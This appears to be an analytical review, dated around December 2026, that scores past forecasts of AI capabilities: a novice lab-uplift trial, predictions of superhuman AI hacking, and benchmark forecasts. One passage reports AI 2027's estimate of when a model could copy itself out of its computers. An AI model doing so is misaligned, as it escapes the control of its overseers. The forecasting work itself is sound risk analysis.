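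For a model to help a novice make something in a laboratory, the novice has to ask about the right problem and include the relevant details, and the model has to answer correctly. The novice then has to recognise a good answer, carry it out by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. A benchmark such as the Virology Capabilities Test checks only whether the model correctly answers questions that experts have already written.

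In Zhang and colleagues' study, results also depended on the novices' questions and judgement. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same models, so the novices were already losing some of the help available to them. On a written test, they could avoid that loss by copying the model's answer, but in Active Site's laboratory, novices still had to do the experiment.

Newer benchmarks are designed to be closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from the charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) uses a simulator to test how well models plan the assembly of DNA, but it did not directly measure whether models improve results at the bench. *Interpreting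 Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing tasks no longer give useful information about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks, which makes the gains more worrying, although the link to those risks is still theoretical.

### Hands-on skill, poor questions and wrong advice

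The three main explanations for the trial's result are that novices lacked manual skill, asked the AI poor questions, or got wrong answers from it. Better models might not help much if the problem was manual skill, but the benefit could grow quickly if it was the questions or the answers.

Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to put into words, such as how to keep a sample sterile or tell by eye whether cells are healthy. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people acquire laboratory skills from hands-on mentorship and that AI risk assessments neglect this. Some of the participants' reports fit that view. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and a video can show a technique that text describes poorly. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became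 more convinced that it would have helped.

The results by task fit this explanation less well. Cell culture depends heavily on careful handling and visual judgement, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it, and AI showed the clearest sign of helping on this task. Molecular cloning begins with a problem that people can solve entirely on a computer, yet AI did not improve the final success rate. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that AI would help most with cloning, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%. The actual rates were 18% without AI and 16% with it.

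Participants may also have used the models badly. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong or incomplete, and don't know what to ask next. Of the participants with AI, 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Those who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a benefit, and the amount of use is a poor measure of how well they used it.

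The evidence that the models gave wrong advice has become much stronger since the trial came out. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that they often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published a closer analysis of the conversations and laboratory notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* It concentrates on the part of the cloning task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA.

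Only 29 of the 77 people with AI made choices in their last attempts that could have succeeded, and 12 completed the task. Thirty-three used the right pieces, but four of those chose an unsuitable method of joining them. The original count had suggested that more people got the thinking right and then failed at the manual work, because it included all 56 who had requested the right pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

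| People with AI who had a workable plan | Completed the cloning task | Success rate at the manual stage |
|---|---|---|
| 56 (original count) | 12 | 21% |
| 29 (recount) | 12 | up to 41% |

The recount suggests that manual skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task. That is 32% of the whole AI group, compared with 18% of the people without AI. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. Some of the wrong choices may also have come from participants ignoring or misunderstanding good advice from a model.

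According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these serious mistakes. They also handle badly written questions much better, which would reduce the second and third problems. The researchers conclude that future trials could find more uplift. This is plausible, but the comparison measures the accuracy of advice, and accurate advice on a screen led forecasters to expect too much in 2025. Even with better advice on cloning, participants would still have to produce the virus, and only 18% of those with AI succeeded at that.

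### Whether inexperience protects anyone

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026), the SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak made a broader case against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They argue that the term lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole protocol reliably, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions, or to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented, can take years.

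They accept that the expert end of this range is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and high-school students take part in an international competition to engineer biological systems.

The trial supports part of this argument. Within eight weeks and without instruction, about four in five participants learned to pipette accurately, and a majority learned to grow cells. But only 6% completed all three core tasks, so learning the basic techniques was not enough to do everything the work required. Biology students also usually have teachers beside them, the sort of mentorship that Olvera considers essential.

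Jia and colleagues disagree with Olvera mainly about which skills a dangerous project needs. The trial can't settle this because its tasks were harmless stand-ins. But for security planning, Jia and colleagues have the better argument, because society can't rely on a lack of experience to protect it if tens of thousands of people gain that experience every year.

### Predictions for a repeat

The best test of all this would be to run the same trial with newer models. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the work, but no results from a repeat appear to have been reported by early December 2026. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues were still writing about what future trials might find.

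According to METR (2026), the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, though the post's author thinks later trials could be faster. Some biology benchmarks cost about as much, but developers can run them on a new model as soon as it exists, whereas a trial with people has to be repeated from the start.

By the time a trial's results are published, the models it tested are out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on newer models and found that 44% had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened considerably. Many of the findings that disappeared described mistakes that newer models no longer make. Their study didn't involve novices in laboratories, but it is a good reason not to assume that Active Site's result holds for the models of late 2026.

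The forecasters who knew the 2025 result expected only slow change. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. These forecasts may be too low, because the forecasters made them before SecureBio and RAND showed how much of the failure at cloning came before the manual work.

A repeat of the 2025 trial with the same number of people could easily fail to detect a rise in the AI group's success rate to 7% or 11%. In a group of 77, 7% is five or six successes and 11% is eight or nine, compared with four in 2025. A trial using the same kind of one-sided test would need roughly 340 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% without AI to 10% with it. A smaller trial could detect a much larger effect. When the institute asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat had found success rates of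 25% with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk of a large epidemic in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

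## Predictions of superhuman hacking, 2023 to 2025, and how they were received

Hacking doesn't require the manual skill that novices needed in Active Site's laboratory, so higher test scores might translate into real ability sooner than in biology. Between 2023 and 2025, three public forecasts extrapolated from AI trends to predict that models would hack better than people. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, expected this by 2030. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thought AI might be able to disable a country's armed forces by about the end of the decade. The scenario AI 2027 predicted superhuman hacking in 2027.

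### Hacking as a by-product of coding

In June 2023, three months after GPT-4 came out, *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) described a hypothetical large model of 2030. Steinhardt thought people underestimated AI because they pictured current systems with a few improvements that felt reasonable. He preferred to measure the past rate of progress, extend it, and then consider what might speed it up or slow it down.

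He combined two published projections to estimate that training would take 10²⁸ calculations, about 33,000 times as many as GPT-3. He used this figure to estimate how many copies of the model its developer could run, not how well the model would hack. Together, the copies could do 1.8 million years of work at human speed (range 400,000 to 10 million). He also expected each copy to work about five times as fast as a person (range 0.5 to 20). These ranges cover only the middle half of the outcomes he considered likely, and he thought they were probably still too narrow.

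Steinhardt based his forecast of ability on test scores. GPT-4 had beaten a strong human baseline on one set of programming problems. On a much harder set, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, was that AI would reach a score in 2027 that only the very best programmers could match. Steinhardt expected hacking to improve along with coding, and thought models could search large bodies of code for flaws more thoroughly than people do. Because it is easy to check whether an exploit works, a model could also practise on open-source software before attacking a real target. He concluded that the 2030 model could "rapidly execute sophisticated cyberattacks against large numbers of targets in parallel". He called this and his other main predictions his median bet.

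The post offered one piece of evidence about hacking itself, a report that ChatGPT had produced malware that keeps changing its own code to avoid detection. One reader replied that such malware wasn't very advanced and that they had made some as a university project. Another pointed out that the report seemed to describe only a design for malware that would send requests to ChatGPT. Steinhardt thanked both and removed the link. This did little to weaken his argument, but it left him with no trend in hacking to extend, only a trend in programming and his judgment that hacking would follow.

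### Adding up orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, tried to get from compute to ability more directly. He measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a new method gets the same result from a tenth of the compute, effective compute has grown tenfold. He counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so that he could add the gains:

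log₁₀(growth in effective compute) = log₁₀(growth in compute) + log₁₀(gain from algorithms)

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess 5 |

Aschenbrenner's best guess of five orders of magnitude is a little high. It assumes two from algorithms and three from compute, but he called two from compute very likely and three only plausible. He also estimated that each source adds half an order of magnitude a year, which gives a total of four over the four years he was comparing. The total reaches nearly five only if the period runs the full 4.8 years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027. The difference between four and five is tenfold in effective compute, but at his rate of growth it delays the forecast by only a year.

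Aschenbrenner described a third source of progress, "unhobbling", but left it out of the sum because he could not convert it to the same units. It covers both elicitation, such as better prompts and tools, and further training of an existing model. On a set of METR tasks, the original GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time. OpenAI's further training before release raised this to 20%, and better training, tools and supporting software later raised it to nearly 40%. He thought these gains were about as large as those from compute or algorithms.

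He expected further gains from longer reasoning. The models of 2024 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. If they could use millions of tokens, equivalent to several months of thought, he thought the gain might match that from 1,000 times more training compute. He took this conversion between reasoning and training compute from a study of the board game Hex, and it may be quite different for hacking.

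### From preschooler to expert

The sum gives the growth in effective compute. To relate that growth to ability, Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Effective compute grew by about five orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so he expected another five to produce a jump in ability of the same size, probably to models that outperform the best experts. He wrote that this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

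This is the weakest step, because only one axis of that graph has measured units. Nobody has shown that the distance from preschooler to high-school student equals the distance from high-school student to expert. The 2020 scaling law doesn't settle the question, because it predicts loss, which doesn't correspond to school grades. Even for loss, an "equal jump" could mean two things. Under that law, five orders of magnitude of effective compute cut the loss by 44%, say from 1 to 0.56, and the next five cut it by another 44%, to 0.32. The second improvement matches the first as a proportion but is only a little over half as large in absolute terms.

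A model's place on the scale also depends on the task. GPT-2 could write a passable paragraph, which is beyond a preschooler, but it could barely count to five. GPT-4 beat most high-school students on standard exams, yet without supporting software it solved only about 2% of a set of real programming problems. Aschenbrenner called the comparison highly imperfect and blamed most of GPT-4's weaknesses on hobbling. He may have been right, but that explanation makes the scale hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on hobbling rather than a lack of ability.

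Progress might also slow near the level of human experts, since human writing offers a model little to learn beyond that level. Text was running short as well. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on 15 trillion tokens, while simple deduplication of a huge web archive left about 30 trillion. Aschenbrenner conceded that there was "a very real chance things stall out", but he argued that models could practise, as AlphaGo did when it learned Go from human experts and then surpassed them by playing against itself. Practice suits hacking better than most kinds of work, since exploits are easy to check.

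METR's time horizons have since provided the measured scale he lacked. They show fast growth continuing well after GPT-4, which supports the general direction of his prediction, but they don't mark a point at which a model becomes an expert.

His hacking prediction requires further steps. In a later chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he expected models that could do AI research to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. In a slower version of this timeline, AI far beyond human ability arrives in 2028 or 2029. He wrote that "perhaps some superhuman hacking scheme can deactivate adversary militaries", and that what such AI could do was extremely uncertain. *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter, is less cautious and predicts hacking that can cripple much of an enemy's military force. In both chapters, he based the prediction on his general forecast of AI intelligence,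 not on a measured trend in hacking.

### A horizon for hacking teams

AI 2027, published in April 2025 by a group now called the AI Futures Project, is a detailed story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Unlike the two earlier forecasts, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the story, fitted a curve to hacking scores.

The scores come from Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from four professional-level hacking competitions. The fastest human team on each puzzle took between 2 minutes and 25 hours. Dean fitted an S-curve and predicted that OpenBrain's best internal model would solve 80% of the puzzles by December 2025 and all of them by December 2026. To describe abilities beyond that point, he defined a hacking horizon. An AI has a horizon of a given length if it succeeds at half of the hacking tasks that would take a top team of five people that long, while costing no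 more than the team would.

Competition puzzles are easier than real targets, partly because someone has made sure a solution exists. Dean therefore counted a perfect score on puzzles that take up to 25 hours as a hacking horizon of only 5 hours. He divided by five because he assumed a real attacker would have to try about five approaches before one worked.

The last column of this table is calculated from his horizons.

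| Date | Hacking horizon | Speed of AI research compared with no AI help | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10 minutes | 1.05 times | |
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 1.3 times | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 times | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 5 times | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 25 times | 1 month |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 1,000 times | 2 weeks |

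For the 2027 rows, unlike the earlier ones, Dean tied the horizon to how much AI would speed up AI research, because Cybench would be saturated by then. In the story, that speedup reaches a thousandfold. If the horizon had kept growing sixfold a year, as it does during 2026, it would be 30 hours in December 2027 instead of 200,000. Someone who doubts that AI research will speed up so much can still accept the first three rows.

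Dean also calculated that the August 2027 model could do as much in one working day as 250 top hackers. His definition requires the AI to complete 95% of their tasks, but his calculation starts from the horizon at 50% success. On METR's tasks, even the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so 250 is probably far too high.

Dean used a poll of ten people at a security workshop to estimate when an AI could break out of the computers it runs on. Their answers suggested a horizon of about a year. After allowing for strong security, he gave OpenBrain's best model less than a 1% chance of copying itself to outside computers in December 2026, and a 30% chance a year later. He wrote that many of his predictions were highly uncertain and invited people to disagree.

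### Objections raised at the time

Some researchers doubted that the trends would continue. In a Twitter exchange that a reader copied into the comments on Steinhardt's post, the AI researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan argued that transformers, the design behind current language models, tend to learn shortcuts instead of general methods. A model can then score well on familiar problems without the skill the score seems to show. Tan didn't see how more data or compute would fix this, and wrote, "I just don't buy the superhuman capabilities". Asa Cooper Stickland replied that the models of 2030 might not be transformers and that seven years was a decent amount of time to find something better. Tan agreed, but said the forecast would then depend on new discoveries as well as scaling.

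That was a fair criticism of Steinhardt's method, since nothing in his compute projection implied superhuman skill. Talia Ringer, another participant, made the bolder claim that recent improvements had been "very modest" and that the field was not heading anywhere very interesting. METR's later measurements showed that this claim was wrong.

Other readers of Steinhardt's post thought that defenders would gain at least as much as attackers. One argued that if the owner of a system spends 10 hours securing it and an attacker spends 100 hours looking for flaws, the attacker may succeed. If AI raises these figures to 1,000 and 100,000 hours, the attacker's chances are much worse, because the owner can find and fix most flaws and may even prove mathematically that the software is safe. Others answered that many people run outdated software and that some manufacturers have no process for fixing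 devices they have already sold. Another reader suggested that AI might help unskilled attackers at first and favour defence later, once searching for flaws became a routine part of writing software.

Security specialists were also divided on this. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examined nine published arguments for an advantage to attackers and nine for an advantage to defenders, though it was not a reply to any of these forecasts. One argument for attackers is that they need to succeed only once, and one for defenders is that they design the network and can watch what happens on it. Lohn concluded that the subject was too varied for a single answer.

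The argument about defenders is a good reason not to infer disaster from ability, but it doesn't show that models won't become superhuman hackers. Aschenbrenner avoided it by imagining an attack on a military without comparable AI. Dean accounted for it by asking participants in his workshop how far ahead one country would have to be to sabotage another's AI projects. Their answers implied that the attacker would need a hacking horizon about 23 times as long as its rival's.

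Aschenbrenner's critics also questioned his reasoning and motives. Seth Finkelstein, commenting on a post about *Situational Awareness* on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, found parts of the series well grounded but called others an "unwarranted inference from dubious extreme extrapolation". Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, argued that the series' assumptions needed more scrutiny and noted that Aschenbrenner had an investment fund. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) followed its summary with a "reality check" that mentioned his roots in effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

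An investor in AI can profit when other people expect rapid progress, so it is sensible to check Aschenbrenner's calculation carefully. But he built it from public estimates that anyone can check, and its main weakness, the use of school grades to measure AI ability, does not depend on his motives.

### The record to December 2026

Compute has grown at least as fast as these forecasts assumed. Grok 4, from 2025, used 12 to 60 times the compute estimated for GPT-4 in the figures Aschenbrenner relied on. That is an increase of 1.1 to 1.8 orders of magnitude, compared with about 1.2 on his trend. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach Steinhardt's figure for 2030 in about 2027.

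Hacking ability has also grown fast. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two models from 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, could consistently take over an entire simulated corporate network. The institute estimated that the attacks would take human experts several working days. Dean predicted that by December 2026, models would succeed half the time at hacking tasks that take a team of five people five hours. That is 25 hours of work, or about three working days for one person. The models therefore seem to have reached the predicted level on time or a little early.

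The comparison is rough, because three days of work by one person is not quite the same as five hours by a team of five, and a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one. But GPT-5.6 Sol also found previously unknown flaws in real-world targets while attempting a benchmark run by the security company Irregular.

Most other developments in AI 2027 have happened more slowly. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, estimated that events were moving at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. At 65%, the 20 months from April 2025 to December 2026 would cover 13 months of the scenario and give a hacking horizon of under two hours. Hacking ability seems to have grown faster than that. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent assessment from April 2026, found a similar pattern and wrote that "risks are arriving before the raw capabilities that were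 supposed to produce them". It rated 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track.

AI Futures Project's low grade is partly due to a bad starting point. The group later explained that it had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, before METR published a study that found programmers worked more slowly with AI. In both this forecast and the virology forecast, part of what looked like an error about the pace of progress was an error about the state of AI at the time.

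The group has also postponed the part of the scenario that produces the most extreme hacking figures. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superhuman ability in everything during 2027. The February 2026 review moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, and its authors' own median forecasts were even later. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to AI 2027, reports that by January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, expected AI to surpass the best engineers at AI companies in late 2029. His co-author Eli Lifland expected it in early 2032.

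Aschenbrenner's record is harder to judge because few of his predictions about hacking have dates. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard by an independent author, rated three of his major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It rated as wrong his prediction that openly available models would fade. The continued availability of these models matters for both hacking and biology because their safeguards are easy to remove. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) named revenue as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He had predicted that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure in March was $60 billion, with a few months left before the deadline.

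In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would leak key AI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, which meant by June 2026 at the latest. He was worried about human spies and hackers, not AI ones. He didn't define "key breakthroughs", and a successful theft might never become public, so nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say whether he was right.

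| Prediction | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dean: hacking horizon of 5 hours | December 2026 | On time or a little early |
| AI 2027: general progress during 2025 | End of 2025 | Late, at roughly 60–65% of the predicted pace |
| Aschenbrenner: key breakthroughs leak to China | June 2026 | Impossible to score |
| Dean: hacking horizon of 400 hours | August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner: models can do an AI researcher's job | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
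| Dean: hacking horizon of 200,000 hours | December 2027 | Not yet due, but the scenario's authors now expect the underlying speed-up later |
| Aschenbrenner: hacking that disables armed forces | About 2028–2030 | Not yet due, and too vague to test |
| Steinhardt: superhuman hacking | 2030 | Not yet due, with no test specified |

Even in 2030, it may be hard to agree on whether Steinhardt's hacking prediction was right, because he proposed no exact test for it. A model that searches code faster than any person but fails against a well-defended network could count as superhuman or not, depending on who is judging. He did propose an exact test for mathematics, in a footnote. It gives five random theorems from a particular journal to both the model and the mathematicians at one university, and compares how many each solves and how fast. He gave the model a 50% chance of beating the typical mathematician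 there on both counts.

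## A February 2025 forecast of AI agents' test scores a year later

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which fitted curves to past test scores to predict how well AI agents would score in January 2026 at repairing software, solving hacking puzzles and doing AI research tasks. Unlike Steinhardt's forecast, theirs named exact tests and a date for each. It was 6 percentage points too high for the best agents at software repair and 16 points too low for hacking.

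### Six routes from a date to a score

The researchers, who worked with the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compared six methods. The two simplest predict a test score directly:

score = σ(a·x + b)

Here x is either a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute, σ is again the logistic function, and a and b are fitted constants. Developers often train small models on more text than Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, because small models are cheaper to run. Pimpale and colleagues therefore converted each model's compute to the smallest amount that would reach the same loss.

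The other four methods predict a model's general ability, z, and then convert it to a score:

z = c·x + d

score = σ(e·z + f)

Either release date or compute can be used to predict either of two measures of z. One is the general-ability measure that Ruan and colleagues had extracted from models' scores on many benchmarks. The other is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The site calculates the ratings from these choices, using the same system as chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

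Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast the best model at a given time, not the average one, so they fitted the straight line for z only to models that had set a record. A model set a record if no earlier model (or no model with less compute) did better. They fitted the S-curve to all the models, assuming that a given level of ability leads to the same score whether or not the model set a record. Unlike Ruan and colleagues' method, a method that starts from the release date can forecast the scores of a model that nobody has built yet.

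### The backtest

To choose between the methods, the researchers ran a backtest on 38 models and six benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and graduate-level science. They split the models by release date into four roughly equal groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next one, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on.

The table gives the root mean square error for record-setting models, in percentage points. This kind of average gives extra weight to large errors.

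| Ability measure used | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct prediction) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General ability from benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The researchers chose the method with the second-lowest error, which uses release date to predict a model's Chatbot Arena rating, then uses that rating to predict its test score. They chose it because almost all leading models have a Chatbot Arena rating. Developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models, and some of these models lack the benchmark scores needed for the general-ability measure.

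These ratings have no maximum, so they don't saturate, but they only measure a model relative to the others on the site. Few models set records, so each backtest error in the table is based on few data points. The backtest also used six question-answering benchmarks, whereas the forecast was about agents that work through a task over many steps.

### Two levels of elicitation

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the unfixed code, and its repair has to pass tests it can't see. Cybench is the set of 40 hacking puzzles that Dean later used for AI 2027. RE-Bench has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. Scores can go higher than 1, and the researchers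 assumed a maximum of 1.67.

The forecasters ran 17 models on the software and hacking tests with a deliberately simple agent. It had two command-line tools and a file editor, and could use at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. With this agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public agent built around the same model solved 62.2%.

Because the gap was so large, they made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecast used only results from the simple agent, and the high one added the best published results. For RE-Bench, they had eight models' scores from METR, which had put little effort into elicitation, so they made only a low forecast.

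| Test | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for 90% (for RE-Bench, a score of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | March 2026 |
| Cybench | Low | 55% | June 2027 |
| Cybench | High | 66% | December 2026 |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | December 2026 |

The 95% intervals around the dates are wide. For high elicitation, they run from October 2025 to September 2027 on SWE-bench Verified and from April 2026 to April 2029 on Cybench. On RE-Bench, the interval covers almost eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033. The researchers calculated them by refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamples of their data. The intervals therefore reflect how much the forecast depends on which models happened to be in the data, but they can't account for a change in how developers build models.

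### Software repair

The best result at the start of 2026 was 80.9%, which Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The high forecast was 6 points above that.

The record score passed 87% about three months later than forecast, and 90% only about a month later than forecast. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists three leading models released between late November and late February, all with scores between 80.6% and 80.9%. In April, Anthropic reported 93% for Claude Mythos Preview, which took the record past both levels at once. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress that cites the 93% score, called the forecast "largely on point".

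The low forecast, 54%, did much worse. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that the benchmark's maintainers ran the current generation of models with one small agent of their own. Pimpale and colleagues had used a similar setup, but their agent had more tools. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) lists Opus 4.5 first with 76.8%, about 23 points above the forecast. *AI in 2025*, a review by the research group FAR.AI, gives 74% for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which would still make the forecast 20 points too low.

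An S-curve drawn through the two low forecasts, 54% in January 2026 and 90% in January 2028, reaches Opus 4.5's score of 76.8% in about January 2027, more than a year after the model came out in November 2025. The 90% forecast was at least 16 months too late. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% with the same kind of small agent. Opus 5 used about 1.1 million tokens per problem, well within the limit Pimpale and colleagues had set.

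I think the more interesting error is in the gap between the two forecasts.

The researchers forecast that high elicitation would score 33 points above low elicitation in January 2026, but the actual gap for Opus 4.5 was about 4 points. Newer models seem to need much less help from the software around them, perhaps because developers now train them to work as agents. This matters more for misuse risk than the 6-point error, because a person with a basic set-up can use nearly all of the model's ability.

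### Hacking puzzles

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives 82% as the best Cybench score by the end of 2025. Opus 4.5 achieved it by solving 32 of the 39 puzzles that Anthropic ran. Mantic's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* sets out the rules for that figure, which allowed any supporting software and most other forms of elicitation. The score is therefore best compared with the high forecast of 66%, which was 16 points too low. An S-curve through the forecasts of 66% for January 2026 and 90% for December 2026 reaches 82% in about July, about seven months after Opus 4.5 did.

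The score depends somewhat on which puzzles are used. *Cybench*, a web page that copies figures from one of Anthropic's later reports, lists a score of 89% for Opus 4.5 on 35 of the 40 puzzles. If the model had failed the other five, it would have scored 78% on the full set, still 12 points above the forecast.

Models also passed 90% well before the forecast date of December 2026, though sources disagree about which model did it first. The same web page lists a perfect score on the first attempt for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. AI World reports that Opus 4.6 reached about 100% only when allowed up to 30 attempts, and that Mythos Preview was the first to do it in one. The forecast date was thus eight to ten months too late. A February date would fall outside the 95% interval, and an April date would fall right at its edge. Both perfect scores cover only 35 of the 40 puzzles, or 87.5%,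 so on a strict reading a model would also have to solve at least one of the missing five to pass 90%.

The low-elicitation forecast of 55% is harder to score, because there seems to be no Cybench run that tested the January 2026 models with one simple agent. TakeoverBench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% in September 2025. If that counts as low elicitation, models reached the predicted score at least three months early.

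The forecast missed partly because few people had tried hard to get good Cybench scores by early 2025. Pimpale and colleagues suspected this when they saw that their low- and high-elicitation forecasts were only 11 points apart. Their "high elicitation" data for hacking probably did not reflect a very strong effort to raise scores.

Human forecasters made a similar mistake. Epoch AI's figures come from a survey in which 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, predicted scores for the end of 2025.

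| Test | Fitted curve, high elicitation | Median survey answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |

Epoch AI partly blames the survey's low Cybench forecast on respondents who didn't extrapolate existing trends. Pimpale and colleagues did extrapolate, but their forecast was only four points closer to the actual score. Dean's forecast of 80%, published two months later, was much closer.

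### AI research tasks

The best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The fitted curve's forecast was 0.73 and the survey's median answer was 1.1, so human judgement was much more accurate on this test.

However, the forecast assumed low elicitation, whereas Gemini 3 Pro was tested with more. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and for most tasks the best attempt counted, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google DeepMind also left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. If Gemini 3 Pro had scored zero on both, its average would have been 0.81, still above the forecast. The effect of the 16 attempts is harder to correct for, so the error of 0.40 is best treated as an upper estimate.

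Gemini 3 Pro passed a score of 1 about 13 months before the forecast date, within the forecast's very wide interval. Passing that score did not mean that AI could replace AI researchers, and Google DeepMind judged that the model was still substantially below the alert level in its own safety rules.

### Why a score near the ceiling flatters a forecast

An error of 6 points on SWE-bench Verified looks much better than one of 16 points on Cybench, but part of the difference comes from where the scores lie. On an S-curve, a small change in underlying ability changes the score by roughly:

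change in score ≈ s × (1 − s) × change in ability

Here s is the current score as a fraction, and ability is measured in the units used inside σ. The multiplier is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.11 at 87% and 0.05 at 95%, so the same error in ability produces a smaller error in the score as the score approaches the maximum.

Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 66% on Cybench, and the actual score was 82%, which means the odds of success were about 2.3 times higher than predicted. If they had underestimated the odds by the same factor on SWE-bench Verified, where they predicted 87%, the actual score would have been 94%, and the error would have been 7 points instead of 16.

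The range of plausible forecasts was also narrow. In December 2024, two months before the forecast, OpenAI had announced a score of 71.7% for o3, which Pimpale and colleagues did not include in their data. A forecast of no progress beyond o3 would have been 9 points too low, and a forecast of a perfect score would have been 19 points too high. The fitted curve was off by 6 points, only 3 points better than the forecast of no progress. On Cybench, where the best score was 35% when the survey began, a forecast of no progress would have been 47 points too low. Judged by improvement over a forecast of no progress, the hacking forecast was the more useful of the two, despite its larger error.

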